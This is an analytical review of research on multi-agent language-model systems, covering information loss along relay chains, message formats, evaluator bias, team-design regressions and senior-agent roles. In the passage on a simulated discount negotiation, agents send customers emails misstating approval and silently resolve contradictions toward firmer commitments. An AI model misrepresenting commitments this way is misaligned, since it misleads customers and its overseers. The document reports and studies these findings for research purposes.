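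The report scores better than the tool on both log loss and the Brier score, but worse on the company's own losses. Bröcker thought such disagreements were likely whenever neither forecast contains all the information in the other. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and conclude that the rule has to suit the application. Posterior distortion is a better measure than a count of rounds, as Remark 4 states, but it shows how reliable the decision is only if the scoring rule reflects the losses at stake.

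Log-loss distortion does provide a guarantee for all decisions with bounded losses. If every loss lies between 0 and L, a result in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) implies, with information in nats, that

V(M) − V(H) ≤ L √(I(Y; H | M)/2)

where V now measures the loss from the decision itself. The guarantee can be very loose. For the merged report, with L = 100 units, it allows a loss of up to about 20 units, when the actual loss is 2.25. To guarantee a loss below 1 unit, the distortion would have to be below 0.0002 nats. There is no similar guarantee in the other direction, since a company with a threshold of 50 percent loses nothing from the same report.

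### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 8 assumes a finite set of possible answers so that Ao and colleagues can write each posterior as a list of probabilities. A verdict on a contract or a multiple-choice question meets this condition, but an essay or a business plan has no list of possible answers to which a reader could assign probabilities. The general approach is not limited to finite sets, because proper scoring rules also exist for numerical outcomes such as temperatures.

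The theorem also requires true posteriors, which depend on how often each kind of evidence leads to each message. In the supplier example, the reader can arrive at 82 percent only by knowing how often the relay reverses its findings. With true posteriors, log-loss distortion can't exceed the logarithm of the number of answers, which is 0.693 nats for two answers and 1.386 for four. Distortion calculated from a model's own probabilities has no such limit, because the model's log loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to the correct answer. This distortion can also be negative, because a model may do better with a short summary than with a long file. Ao and colleagues treat a model's probabilities only as proxies for the posteriors in the theorem.

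Finally, M must come from H alone, apart from random choices that carry no further information about the answer. Suppose the original file leaves every supplier at 50 percent, but one agent looks up delivery records that move the probability to 90 or 10 percent. If H held only the original file, the formula would give a distortion of 0.511 nats, even though the lookup reduced the achievable loss by 0.368 nats. Including the delivery records in H fixes this, because the formula then measures only what the agents lost after finding them. When several agents hold different evidence, H must include all of it, and the distortion then also covers whatever they failed to report.

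## What happened when a question was passed along a chain of agents?

Theorem 8 gives how much an ideal reader loses when a message is lossy, but only an experiment can show how much real agents lose. Ao and colleagues ran one for the March 2026 version of their paper, using 200 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from high-school to professional level. Each question has four options, so guessing should get about 25 percent right. The agents ran on two OpenAI models from 2025: gpt-4.1-mini, a small general model, and o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers.

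### Accuracy with one to five agents

In the baseline, a single agent read the question and answered it. In the relay conditions, only the first agent saw the question. Its instructions included "Do NOT answer the question", so it wrote a message about the question instead. Every later agent saw only the message from the agent before it, and the last one had to choose A, B, C or D.

| Agents | Model | Runs | Accuracy |
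|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-4.1-mini | 5,973 | 90.7% |
| 2 | gpt-4.1-mini | 2,000 | 41.2% |
| 3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 5,138 | 43.5% |
| 5 | gpt-4.1-mini | 1,993 | 22.5% |
| 1 | o4-mini | 6,000 | 89.9% |
| 3 | o4-mini | 1,275 | 37.0% |

The number of agents was enough to predict the broad pattern. One agent did very well, two or three did badly, and five did no better than guessing. The only difference it didn't predict was between two and three agents, which was small and within the margins of error. Stronger reasoning didn't help, since o4-mini lost 53 points with three agents, while gpt-4.1-mini, the weaker reasoner, lost 47.

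In theory, accuracy should fall with each stage if every stage loses information. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models a yes-or-no vote that passes through several unreliable steps with no new evidence added. Each step multiplies the vote's bias (its advantage over a coin flip) by the same factor γ. The bias after L steps is therefore γ^L times the original, so for a given γ, the number of steps determines exactly what fraction is lost. The two relays in the supplier example fit this model, because each reduced the distance from 50 percent by a fifth.

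The MMLU relay doesn't follow this rule. The first handoff removed about three-quarters of the single agent's advantage over guessing. If the second had removed the same share of what remained, accuracy would have fallen to about 29 percent, but the three-agent chain scored 43.5 percent. Most of the loss came when the question first became a message, and the second handoff did not measurably reduce accuracy further.

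The score of 22.5 percent with five agents is puzzling because it is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The published margin of 1.8 points matches a calculation that treats all 1,993 runs as independent, but the runs come from only 200 questions. Repeated runs of one question tend to succeed or fail together, so the true margin is probably wide enough to include 25 percent. The answer options may also have been lost along the chain, in which case the last agent could not have known which letter to choose, even if it had worked out the answer. If it always chose the same letter, its score would be the share of questions with that letter as the answer, which could be below 25 percent.

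### How unusual was this chain?

The relay was much more restrictive than most working systems. Each question had four options, so the first agent could have sent its answer as a single letter for the last agent to repeat, but the instructions told it not to answer. Copying out the question would also have worked, but the first agent evidently seldom did so in a usable form. The drop from 90.7 to 41.2 percent therefore measures the effect of one set of instructions, and a two-agent system with different instructions could have shown almost no drop.

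In practice, later agents usually have access to the task. Anthropic's lead agent, for example, has the user's question when it writes the final answer. Often one agent drafts an answer and a second reviews it with access to some of the evidence. AFlow, a method that automatically searches for good agent designs, produced draft-and-review designs for several benchmarks.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines this arrangement by varying whether the reviewer has its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or database schemas, and whether it sees the draft. An ideal reviewer could ignore the draft whenever the evidence contradicted it, so seeing the draft would do no harm. The paper reports that real reviewers can't effectively ignore an erroneous message. Access to evidence removes the main handicap of the MMLU relay, but a misleading message can still add excess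 risk.

### Passing on probabilities instead of prose

Ao and colleagues also measured how much the agents' beliefs changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. OpenAI gives developers the logarithms of the highest probabilities for gpt-4.1-mini but not for o4-mini, so this part of the experiment covers only gpt-4.1-mini. Ao and colleagues took the logarithms for the tokens A, B, C and D at the final step, converted them to probabilities and scaled these to add up to 1. For example, logarithms of −0.1, −3, −4 and −5 become 92.4, 5.1, 1.9 and 0.7 percent.

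Agents in the middle of a chain gave no answer, so Ao and colleagues added the follow-up question "If you had to answer now, which letter would you choose?" This gave them a set of probabilities at every stage. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each handoff, and between the single agent's probabilities and the last agent's. They used these divergences as a stand-in for posterior distortion.

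Accuracy also tended to fall more on questions with larger divergence. The correlation was 0.72 with three agents and 0.44 with five, so divergence accounted for about 52 and 19 percent of the variation in accuracy loss between questions. The correlation may be weaker with five agents because that chain still got so few questions right, which leaves less variation to explain.

These correlations are weaker support for posterior distortion than they appear. When the single agent is right and almost certain, the divergence is close to the negative logarithm of the probability that the last agent gave the correct answer. An agent that gives the correct answer a low probability will usually choose a different one, so part of the correlation comes from how the divergence is defined.

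A comparison of message formats is more informative, because it keeps the number of agents fixed. On 50 of the questions, Ao and colleagues ran two three-stage chains. The chain that passed on prose scored 58.1 percent, while the one that passed on probabilities for the four options scored 75.2 percent. They reported an average loss per stage of 8.5 points for prose and 2.8 for probabilities. The number of stages can't explain the 17-point gap, because both chains had three. Ranking the chains by transcript length would probably put the less accurate one first, since a paragraph of analysis takes more space than four probabilities.

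The two chains differed in more than format. An agent has to try to answer the question before it can give probabilities for the options, so the first agent in the probability relay in effect passed along an answer, which the first agent in the prose relay could not do. A fairer comparison would have let that agent state its answer in prose. The experiment shows that the content of a message can matter more than the number of stages, but it doesn't show that numbers are a better format than words.

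The 75.2 percent score should also be compared with the prose relay's 58.1 percent on the same 50 questions, not with its 43.5 percent on all 200 questions in the main results. Using the 43.5 percent figure would nearly double the apparent benefit of probabilities.

### Giving the agent a lookup tool

Ao and colleagues tested whether new evidence helps by writing 200 questions about invented facts and storing the facts in a small knowledge base. gpt-4.1-mini scored 24.3 percent without access to the knowledge base, about what guessing would give, and 82.7 percent with a lookup tool. This fits Corollary 9, but the result was nearly certain in advance because no model could have learned the invented facts in training. The 17.3 percent of questions it still got wrong may be more informative. The knowledge base contained the facts the agent needed, so it either failed to find them or failed to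 use them.

Access to Wikipedia did not help with the MMLU questions. A single agent with it scored 87.2 percent, 3.5 points lower than the agent without it. Combining Wikipedia with a scholarly source and using Wikipedia twice both gave 89.8 percent, so there was no sign that the scholarly source added more than a second Wikipedia search.

One of the paper's figures contradicts this result and shows Wikipedia adding 3.8 points, which implies a baseline of 83.4 percent instead of 90.7. The losses per stage in the format comparison also imply a starting point of about 83.6 percent for both chains. These calculations may have used an earlier baseline in which the single agent did not reason before answering. In the main table, the single agent's prompt asked it to think step by step, whereas the Wikipedia prompt asked only for a letter. The 3.5-point drop may therefore come from the missing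 reasoning, and these data don't establish whether Wikipedia helped or hurt.

### Copying a message and summarizing it

Later experiments show that long chains don't have to lose information. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) studied whether a message's format matters when agents pass it along a chain. Zeng wrote briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Six agents rewrote each brief in turn, each seeing only the previous version. Zeng told them to pass on the complete brief in one of five formats, ranging from free prose to JSON, a structured data format.

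With a strong model, a reader of the sixth message could still answer at least 97.3 percent of questions about the facts, whatever the format. With a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters, the reader could answer only 61 to 82 percent. All these chains had six agents, so the difference came from the model and the format.

The strong model did best with ordinary prose and an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers unchanged. With this format, it lost nothing over six handoffs and used 143 tokens per message, compared with 194 for JSON. In another test, Zeng had the strong agents write a short analysis before each rewrite. They generated 24 to 53 percent more text, but the share of facts that reached the end of the chain changed by less than two percentage points in either direction.

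Zeng concludes that a collapse requires either a weak model or agents that transform the content. The MMLU relay meets the second condition because its first agent had to write about a question without answering it. Zeng's agents had an easier task, since they only had to repeat facts, not decide which ones mattered.

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains. The wrong name was still there three handoffs later in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format. The later agents could not have known the right name, because no other fact in the brief implied it.

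Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied a harder task, in which agents had to work out what to pass on. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In each chain, eight agents played one game each, and every agent left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight games, the chain had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four.

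Liu then varied what the agents could read. When each new player received the complete record of earlier games, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not by itself hurt performance. In a third version, players still received only 300 characters, but each note's writer could read the full record instead of just the previous note and its own game. This recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. For gpt-6.1-sol, the share of rules stated correctly in the notes rose from 24 to 47 percent.

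Both versions had eight agents and the same limit on note length, but in one the agents repeatedly summarized earlier summaries, while in the other they summarized the evidence. Liu's results are the best support here for the view that counts don't measure reliability, because they separate the causes of the loss and include a model from 2026. An agent that received Liu's own 300-character statement of the rules almost always won, so the length limit was not the main obstacle. Longer notes still helped, because they had room for raw observations that a later agent might understand better than the writer had.

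### An evaluator that pushed claims toward the middle

In many systems, a second agent assesses what the first agent found before a decision is made. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, tested this arrangement on LIAR, a collection of political claims that fact-checkers had rated for truth. A collector turned each claim into a neutral report, an evaluator wrote an assessment of the report, and a decider that saw only the assessment chose a rating.

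The first sample had 50 claims, ten for each of five ratings. With gpt-4.1-mini, the system rated 48 percent of them "half-true" and 42 percent "barely-true", although those two ratings were correct for only 40 percent of the sample. It never chose "mostly-true". These totals imply that at least half of its ratings were wrong. A repeat with 500 claims gave 62.8 percent "half-true" and 28.6 percent "barely-true". A single agent spread its ratings more evenly, but that doesn't show that it was more accurate.

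To find where the distinctions disappeared, Fernandez used a separate model to turn each text into a point in space, with similar texts close together. Fernandez then measured the average distance between the centers of the groups with different ratings. The distance hardly changed at the collector but fell by 10.3 percent at the evaluator. The first version of the paper reported a fall of 41.7 percent, but Fernandez corrected this after finding that Italian prompts had distorted the measurements on English claims.

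Fernandez then changed what happened at the middle stage, using a different sample of claims:

| Middle stage | Change in distance between groups | Most common ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical assessment | −16.6% | Barely-true, half-true |
| Balanced arguments for and against | −28.3% | Half-true |
| Search for signs of credibility | +45.0% | Mostly-true, true |
| Report passed on unchanged | +0.2% | False |

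Every row had the same number of stages, but the ratings moved in different directions depending on the evaluator's instructions. Asking the evaluator for balance made the groups hardest to tell apart.

The distance between groups is only a rough guide to what the decider could have learned. The evaluator that looked for signs of credibility had no new evidence, so the 45 percent increase can't mean that its assessments contained more information about the claims than the collector's reports. Passing the report on unchanged preserved the distance, but the decider then favored "false". Fernandez's results are good evidence that an intermediate agent's instructions can shift the final answer, but weaker evidence of how much information the agent destroys. They also rest on small samples and models from 2025.

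### How a personal opinion became an approved discount

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, used newer models in a simulated workplace. A customer wants an 18 percent discount. In a meeting, a finance manager leans toward granting it, but only the pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. Over two rounds, six agents with different roles then update the deal summary, the customer record and the sales forecast, write to the customer and handle approvals. Only the first agent sees the meeting transcript. Ma and colleagues ran the process 150 times with ten models, and a judge model compared each document with the facts.

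The agents kept some kinds of information much better than others. The scope of the discount was wrong in at most 3.3 percent of documents at any stage, but 137 of the 146 first summaries that the judge could assess (94 percent) did not mention that the manager's opinion was only tentative. A check of the main facts would have missed this omission.

The form of the customer record made the problem worse. Its status field allowed only four values, with none for a personal inclination without approval, and its notes were limited to 200 characters. In 41 runs, this record was the first document to misstate whether anyone had approved the discount. Later, when the summary and the record contradicted each other, the agent that combined them chose the version implying a firmer commitment in 41 of 50 cases, and it never pointed out the contradiction.

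Deal summaries misstated the approval decision more often in the second round (38 of 96) than in the first (3 of 146). The two rates are not strictly comparable because fewer runs produced a second summary, but they are no evidence that an extra round prevents errors.

In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Errors of this kind appeared somewhere in 96 runs, but in 60 of those, later agents stopped them before they reached the customer. The sales agent, which decided whether to send the email, stopped them in 35 of the 60. Extra roles can therefore improve reliability when one of them has the power to stop a mistake.

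Ma and colleagues also changed the working conditions while keeping all six roles and both rounds, and ran each condition 30 times. In the baseline, 9 runs ended with a misleading email. With four more fields in the customer record, which gave the agents more room to describe the approval, 12 runs did, and the agents contacted the approver less often than in any other condition. When the agents were told to prefer the less committal version if documents disagreed, the number fell to 5, and they sent as many emails as in the baseline. It was also 5 without the time pressure, but partly because the agents withheld 17 emails instead of 9.

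With only 30 runs per condition, some of these differences may be due to chance. The difference between models was larger. With the same roles and number of rounds, Grok 4.3 sent a misleading email in 1 of 15 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 9.

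## Do more agents, messages or roles go with better results?

The relay experiments mostly kept the number of agents fixed and changed what the agents passed on. Studies that compare many designs test more directly whether systems with more agents, messages or roles get better results. Kim and colleagues ran a large study of this kind, a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

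### One team on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, three agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralized design, three agents debated for three rounds. In the centralized design, a lead agent directed three subagents for up to five rounds. The hybrid design also had a lead agent, but its subagents could message each other directly. All the designs had the same tools and roughly the same token budget for reasoning, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

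The study covered 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The centralized team's results varied enormously between benchmarks:

| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
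| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Every row has the same number of agents, the same roles and the same limit on rounds. The independent design had the worst result of any team, on the crafting tasks, which require planning a sequence of steps. Its success rate was 17.0 percent, 70 percent below the single agent's. The average change from the single agent across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 percent.

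Records of the agents' work suggest an explanation. On financial questions, one subagent could search the news while another searched company filings, so the team covered more sources than a single agent that worked through them in turn. The crafting tasks had little work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The team had one agent handle the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Kim and colleagues consider only the crafting job necessary. In the terms of Corollary 9, the extra agents on the financial team added new signals, while those on the crafting team mostly reported what the others could see.

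### Counts that disagree with one another

Overhead is the number of extra reasoning turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. The hybrid team averaged 44.3 turns and the single agent 7.2, so the hybrid's overhead is 100 × (44.3 − 7.2)/7.2, or 515 percent. Message density is the number of messages between agents per turn. Redundancy is the average similarity of the agents' outputs, which Kim and colleagues calculate by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the word for a different quantity, the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed.

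| Design | Turns | Overhead | Message density | Redundancy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | 0.48 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | 0.41 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | 0.46 | 45.2% |

Among the three designs whose agents exchange messages, the hybrid has the most overhead but the lowest density. Multiplying turns by density gives about 11 messages per task for each. The hybrid could therefore be ranked as communicating the most, the least or about as much as the others, depending on the measure.

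The success rates don't follow any of these rankings closely. The hybrid took six times as many turns as the single agent and did slightly worse. It also used about five times as many tokens per success, so the equal budget evidently didn't cover all the text the agents produced. The independent and decentralized designs both had three agents, but their success rates were more than ten points apart. The independent team was the only one whose agents never communicated, and it did worst, which suggests a team needs some communication. The other three teams differed widely in overhead and density but performed about equally.

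### What the regression shows

Kim and colleagues estimated each factor's contribution with a regression, an equation that predicts success rates from measures of the model, the task and the team. They put all the predictors on a common scale, so a coefficient of 0.01 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor goes with a success rate one percentage point higher when the other predictors are at their averages. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least that far from zero if the true value were zero. Researchers usually call values below 0.05 significant.

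| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 0.040 | −0.074 to 0.155 | 0.487 |
| Overhead | 0.011 | −0.033 to 0.056 | 0.611 |
| Message density | −0.013 | −0.059 to 0.033 | 0.585 |
| Redundancy | 0.006 | −0.038 to 0.050 | 0.780 |
| Error amplification | 0.014 | −0.047 to 0.074 | 0.658 |
| Model's general ability | 0.126 | 0.033 to 0.218 | 0.008 |
| Number of tools | 0.166 | 0.095 to 0.236 | below 0.001 |
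| Single agent's success rate | 0.250 | 0.102 to 0.397 | 0.001 |

None of the counts of agents or communication has a significant coefficient, but this doesn't show that they have no effect, because the estimates are imprecise. The interval for message density runs from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 3.3, and the interval for the number of agents includes a gain of 15.5 points. No team in the main study had more than four agents, so the regression also can't rule out benefits from larger teams.

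Error amplification, which measures how far mistakes spread between agents, was not significant either. It was 17.2 for the independent team and 4.4 for the centralized one. These figures come from an analysis of tokens in the agents' records and don't mean that the independent team gave 17 times as many wrong answers. It failed 63 percent of tasks, and the single agent failed 53 percent. Error amplification had a significant effect in combination with the single agent's success rate, but the results give no general reason to prefer it to the simple counts.

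The data also limit what these coefficients can show. Kim and colleagues used one value of each coordination measure per design, whatever the model or benchmark. Message density therefore has only four different values, and the regression can't show whether attempts with more messages succeed more often than other attempts by the same team. Five designs allow only four independent comparisons, but the equation has six predictors that depend on the design alone (the first five in the table and a measure of efficiency), so the data can't determine a separate effect for all six.

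In the study by Kim and colleagues, knowing how much a team communicated hardly improved predictions of how well it would do. An equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0 percent of the variance in results held back from the fitting. Adding the coordination measures, including overhead, density and redundancy, raised this to 36.3 percent.

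### When the number of agents matters

The number of agents did matter in combination with the single agent's success rate. This interaction has a coefficient of −0.236 (p = 0.004). If b is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the number of agents is

0.040 − 0.236b

More agents go with a gain of about 28 percentage points if b is −1 and a loss of about 20 points if b is 1. An average effect close to zero can therefore come from large effects in opposite directions, so the number of agents is a poor guide to quality unless we also know how hard the task is for one agent.

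The estimated effect changes sign when a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues suggest using a team only below that level. Their financial and crafting results fit this rule, but their office results do not, because a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time and the decentralized team did better, at 66.4 percent. Results on the same benchmark also tend to resemble one another. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the evidence for the interaction weakened, and its p-value rose to 0.105.

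The rule matched 94 percent of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but each benchmark used only 20 tasks, so chance may account for some of the matches. A model that scores low by bad luck when working alone will usually score higher on a second attempt, with or without a team.

The full equation was less accurate on newer models. It had correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of the held-out combinations in the original data. When Kim and colleagues applied it to three later models on web research, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best each time, with a success rate of 56 percent. The hybrid team actually scored between 39 and 44 percent, and a centralized or decentralized team did best with every model.

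### Does more frequent communication help?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve for the success rate S and the message density c, leaving out the designs whose agents never exchange messages:

S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

They report that this curve explains 68 percent of the variance and conclude that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. This would give some support to message density as a measure of quality, at least up to that level.

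However, the curve rests on only three densities, two of which are almost the same, and it doesn't fit the third. It gives success rates of 48.0 percent for the decentralized team and 46.6 percent for the centralized one, both close to the actual rates, but 33.0 percent for the hybrid, whose actual rate was 45.2 percent. The three averages fit better with the simpler view that density made little difference to success.

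Another measure in the study is closer to posterior distortion. Kim and colleagues sampled ten lines of reasoning before the agents coordinated and ten afterwards, and used them to estimate how much coordination reduced uncertainty about whether the attempt would succeed. On financial questions, the reduction averaged 1.4 bits in successful attempts and 0.4 bits in failed ones. Its correlation with the team's advantage over a single agent was 0.71 on these questions, but only 0.18 on the crafting tasks, and it was also weak on web research.

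A reduction of 1.4 bits corresponds to a change in the predicted chance of success from 50 to about 96 percent. A change from 50 to 4 percent would give the same reduction, because the measure reflects only how certain the prediction is. It also relies on the models' own predictions, which may be wrong. The financial results are encouraging for measures based on probabilities, but they don't test posterior distortion.

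### Larger groups

In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its best result with fewer agents when the agents debated, so the best number depended on the model.

Dochkina found no significant difference between groups of 64 and 256 agents. In teams of 8 to 64 agents with fixed roles, the judge model's average quality score stayed between 0.949 and 0.955. The maximum score was 1, so extra agents had little room to improve the result. In the groups of 256, about 45 percent of the agents chose not to contribute, so far fewer than 256 took part in the work.

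Group size can have large effects without improving quality. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that interaction between language models can magnify their biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences. These effects did not change steadily with group size. Predicting how a group will behave may therefore require knowing its size, but a larger group is not a sign of better decisions.

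Broader comparisons also give mixed results. *MoCo* (2026) tested methods of combining models, from having them exchange text to combining their parameters. The combinations beat individual models in 61.0 percent of cases and benefited most from using different kinds of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes research in which two models working together on coding did worse than one alone.

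Comparisons based on a working system's records can also mislead when harder questions get more agents. Anthropic, for example, instructs its lead agent to use one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for direct comparisons, and more than ten for complex research. Attempts with many agents could therefore fail more often than attempts with few, even if every extra agent helped.

### Tokens spent on reading and tokens spent on talking

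In Anthropic's 2025 analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance, while token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 percent. Anthropic concludes that using several agents helps mainly because together they can use enough tokens on a task.

In a web search, however, agents use some tokens to read new pages and others to discuss old ones. Suppose reading a page uses 2,000 tokens and each page has a 1 percent chance of containing the fact that settles a question. After reading 50 pages, which uses 100,000 tokens, the agents have a 39 percent chance of having found it. If they use another 100,000 tokens to read 50 new pages, the chance rises to 63 percent. If they use those tokens to discuss the first 50 pages instead, the transcript grows to the same length but contains no new evidence, and the chance stays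 at 39 percent.

The discussion could still reduce excess risk if an agent had overlooked the fact on a page it had read.

Anthropic gives an example in which wider searching helped. Its research system had to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Subagents divided the search and found the answer, while a single agent searching sequentially did not. On Anthropic's internal research tests, the multi-agent system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent. In the study by Kim and colleagues, which kept reasoning budgets roughly equal, the best team gained only 9.2 percent on web research.

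Even tokens spent on searching don't always produce new evidence. Anthropic's early agents sometimes kept looking for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent only briefly told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The duplicated searches made the transcript longer but probably added few new facts.

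Anthropic doesn't break down its token counts by purpose, so we can't tell from its 80 percent figure how much of the benefit came from reading. It does report that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Token counts are therefore a poor basis for comparing systems that use different models, even on a search task where the counts otherwise work well.

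### What a role label changes

Adding or renaming a role may not change what the agents do. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this by marking the chair, the critic or nobody as accountable for the team's result. They left the models, instructions and other roles unchanged. Each version of the team answered ten school mathematics problems, and the researchers repeated the test three times.

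When the agents voted on the answer, average accuracy was 60 percent with an accountable chair, 57 percent with an accountable critic and 60 percent with neither. When they debated, average accuracy was between 73 and 77 percent. Within a single repeat, the gap between the best and worst versions averaged 17 points, so the differences between the averages were well within the noise.

The voting and debate procedures never used the accountability mark, so any difference in scores between marked and unmarked teams was due to chance. The result shows how much scores can vary when nothing relevant has changed, which is a reason for caution about small experiments. It provides little evidence about accountability that affects how a team works.

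Chen and colleagues also tested LLM-Blender, which combines several drafts into one answer. In their version, the accountable agent writes that answer, so moving the mark from the chair to the critic also changed the model that wrote it, from GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek. On questions that require combining several facts, the average score rose from 0.34 to 0.42 in one set of three repeats and from 0.34 to 0.48 in another. This fits Theorem 7, in which a role matters only through the messages it leads to.

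The best model for a role isn't always the one a job title would suggest. On web research, Kim and colleagues paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company and tried each as the lead agent. With all three pairs, the team did better when the stronger model worked as the subagents:

| Pair | Stronger model leads | Weaker model leads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
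| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, although all three are in the same direction. One plausible reason is that the subagents do the searching, so a weak subagent may never find the evidence its leader needs.

### Should agents choose their own roles?

Dochkina compared teams with a central coordinator with teams whose agents chose their own roles. In the coordinated teams, one agent assigned the roles and the others worked at the same time. In the self-organizing teams, the agents worked one after another, and each read the finished work of those before it. With 16 agents, the self-organizing teams scored 12 to 14 percent higher with all three models tested.

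The agents in these teams had more freedom, but they also had more information, since agents that work at the same time can't read one another's results. Dochkina's comparison of free and fixed roles comes closer to testing role choice alone. Letting agents choose their roles raised the score by 3.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 9.6 percent with GLM-5. Dochkina interprets this as a difference between stronger and weaker models, but two models are too few to establish that.

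The way agents shared their work made a larger difference. In a pilot with eight agents that chose their own roles, teams that worked in sequence scored 0.724. Teams whose agents first announced their intentions and then worked at the same time scored 0.510, even though they used two rounds and twice as many model calls. An announced plan contains less evidence than finished work, so the message content may explain much of the gap. All of Dochkina's tasks were artificial and scored by language models, so the results may not carry over to real work.

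The number of different roles was even less informative. Teams of 64 agents invented 5,010 role names during the experiment, four more than teams of 8. The agents made up new names for each task, so a high count reflected their freedom to rename themselves more than any lasting division of labor.

### Do senior agents do their job?

Many designs rely on a senior agent to judge what the others report. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model a senior role based on a real institution, wrote the junior agents' material in advance, and changed one feature of that material at a time.

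In the peer-review test, senior agents decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. They had the full paper, the rebuttal to the reviews, and four reviews. Three reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was specific and argued for it. Across all eight models, the senior agents followed the vague majority in 48 percent of cases, with rates from 20 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 71 percent for GLM-5.3. Every model had the same role and task, so the role alone was a poor guide to how an agent would do the job.

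Following the majority isn't necessarily a mistake, because reviews can contain useful evidence and the actual decision may have been wrong. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with that decision 31 percent of the time, so the reviews added an average of 17 points to that rate. Removing the numerical scores barely changed the results, which suggests that the agents responded to the reviewers' opinions, not just their ratings.

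The test had two senior roles. An area chair made a recommendation, and a program chair made the final decision with access to the same paper and reviews. The two agreed in 933 of 944 cases, so adding the program chair meant another stage and more text but almost never changed the outcome.

The other tests show that performance depends on the duty. Judges with access to the correct court record repeated a false statement planted in a lawyer's argument in only 2.9 percent of rulings. They may have checked the record, or they may have remembered the case from training. Chairs of parliamentary inquiries did much worse at passing on the limits of the evidence. In 47 percent of the cases where they cited a witness's claim, they left out both limitations the witness had attached to it. Three human annotators put that rate anywhere from 14 to 85 percent, so the comparison between models is more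 reliable than the figure.

Explaining the duties of a role had more effect than the title alone. When Xie and colleagues told the senior agents what the job required, such as deciding independently of how many reviewers agreed, the agents followed the vague majority 28 percent of the time, down from 48 percent. The rate of omitted limitations fell from 47 to 33 percent. But the senior agents also followed a good majority less often. When three specific reviews supported the conference's actual decision, agreement with them fell from 99 to 91 percent.

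These tests don't show whether adding a senior agent improves a system, because Xie and colleagues had no comparison without a hierarchy. They do mention a more direct test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which agents developed games together. Adding a prompt that set up a "CEO hierarchy" made little difference.

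## What is left of multi-agent gains when information and compute are held equal?

When a team of agents beats a single agent, the team has often had more information or compute. In Remark 3 of their March 2026 paper, Ao and colleagues point out that evaluators often credit gains to better coordination even when the systems also differ in their tools, retrieved text or transcript length. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of organization from the effect of information.

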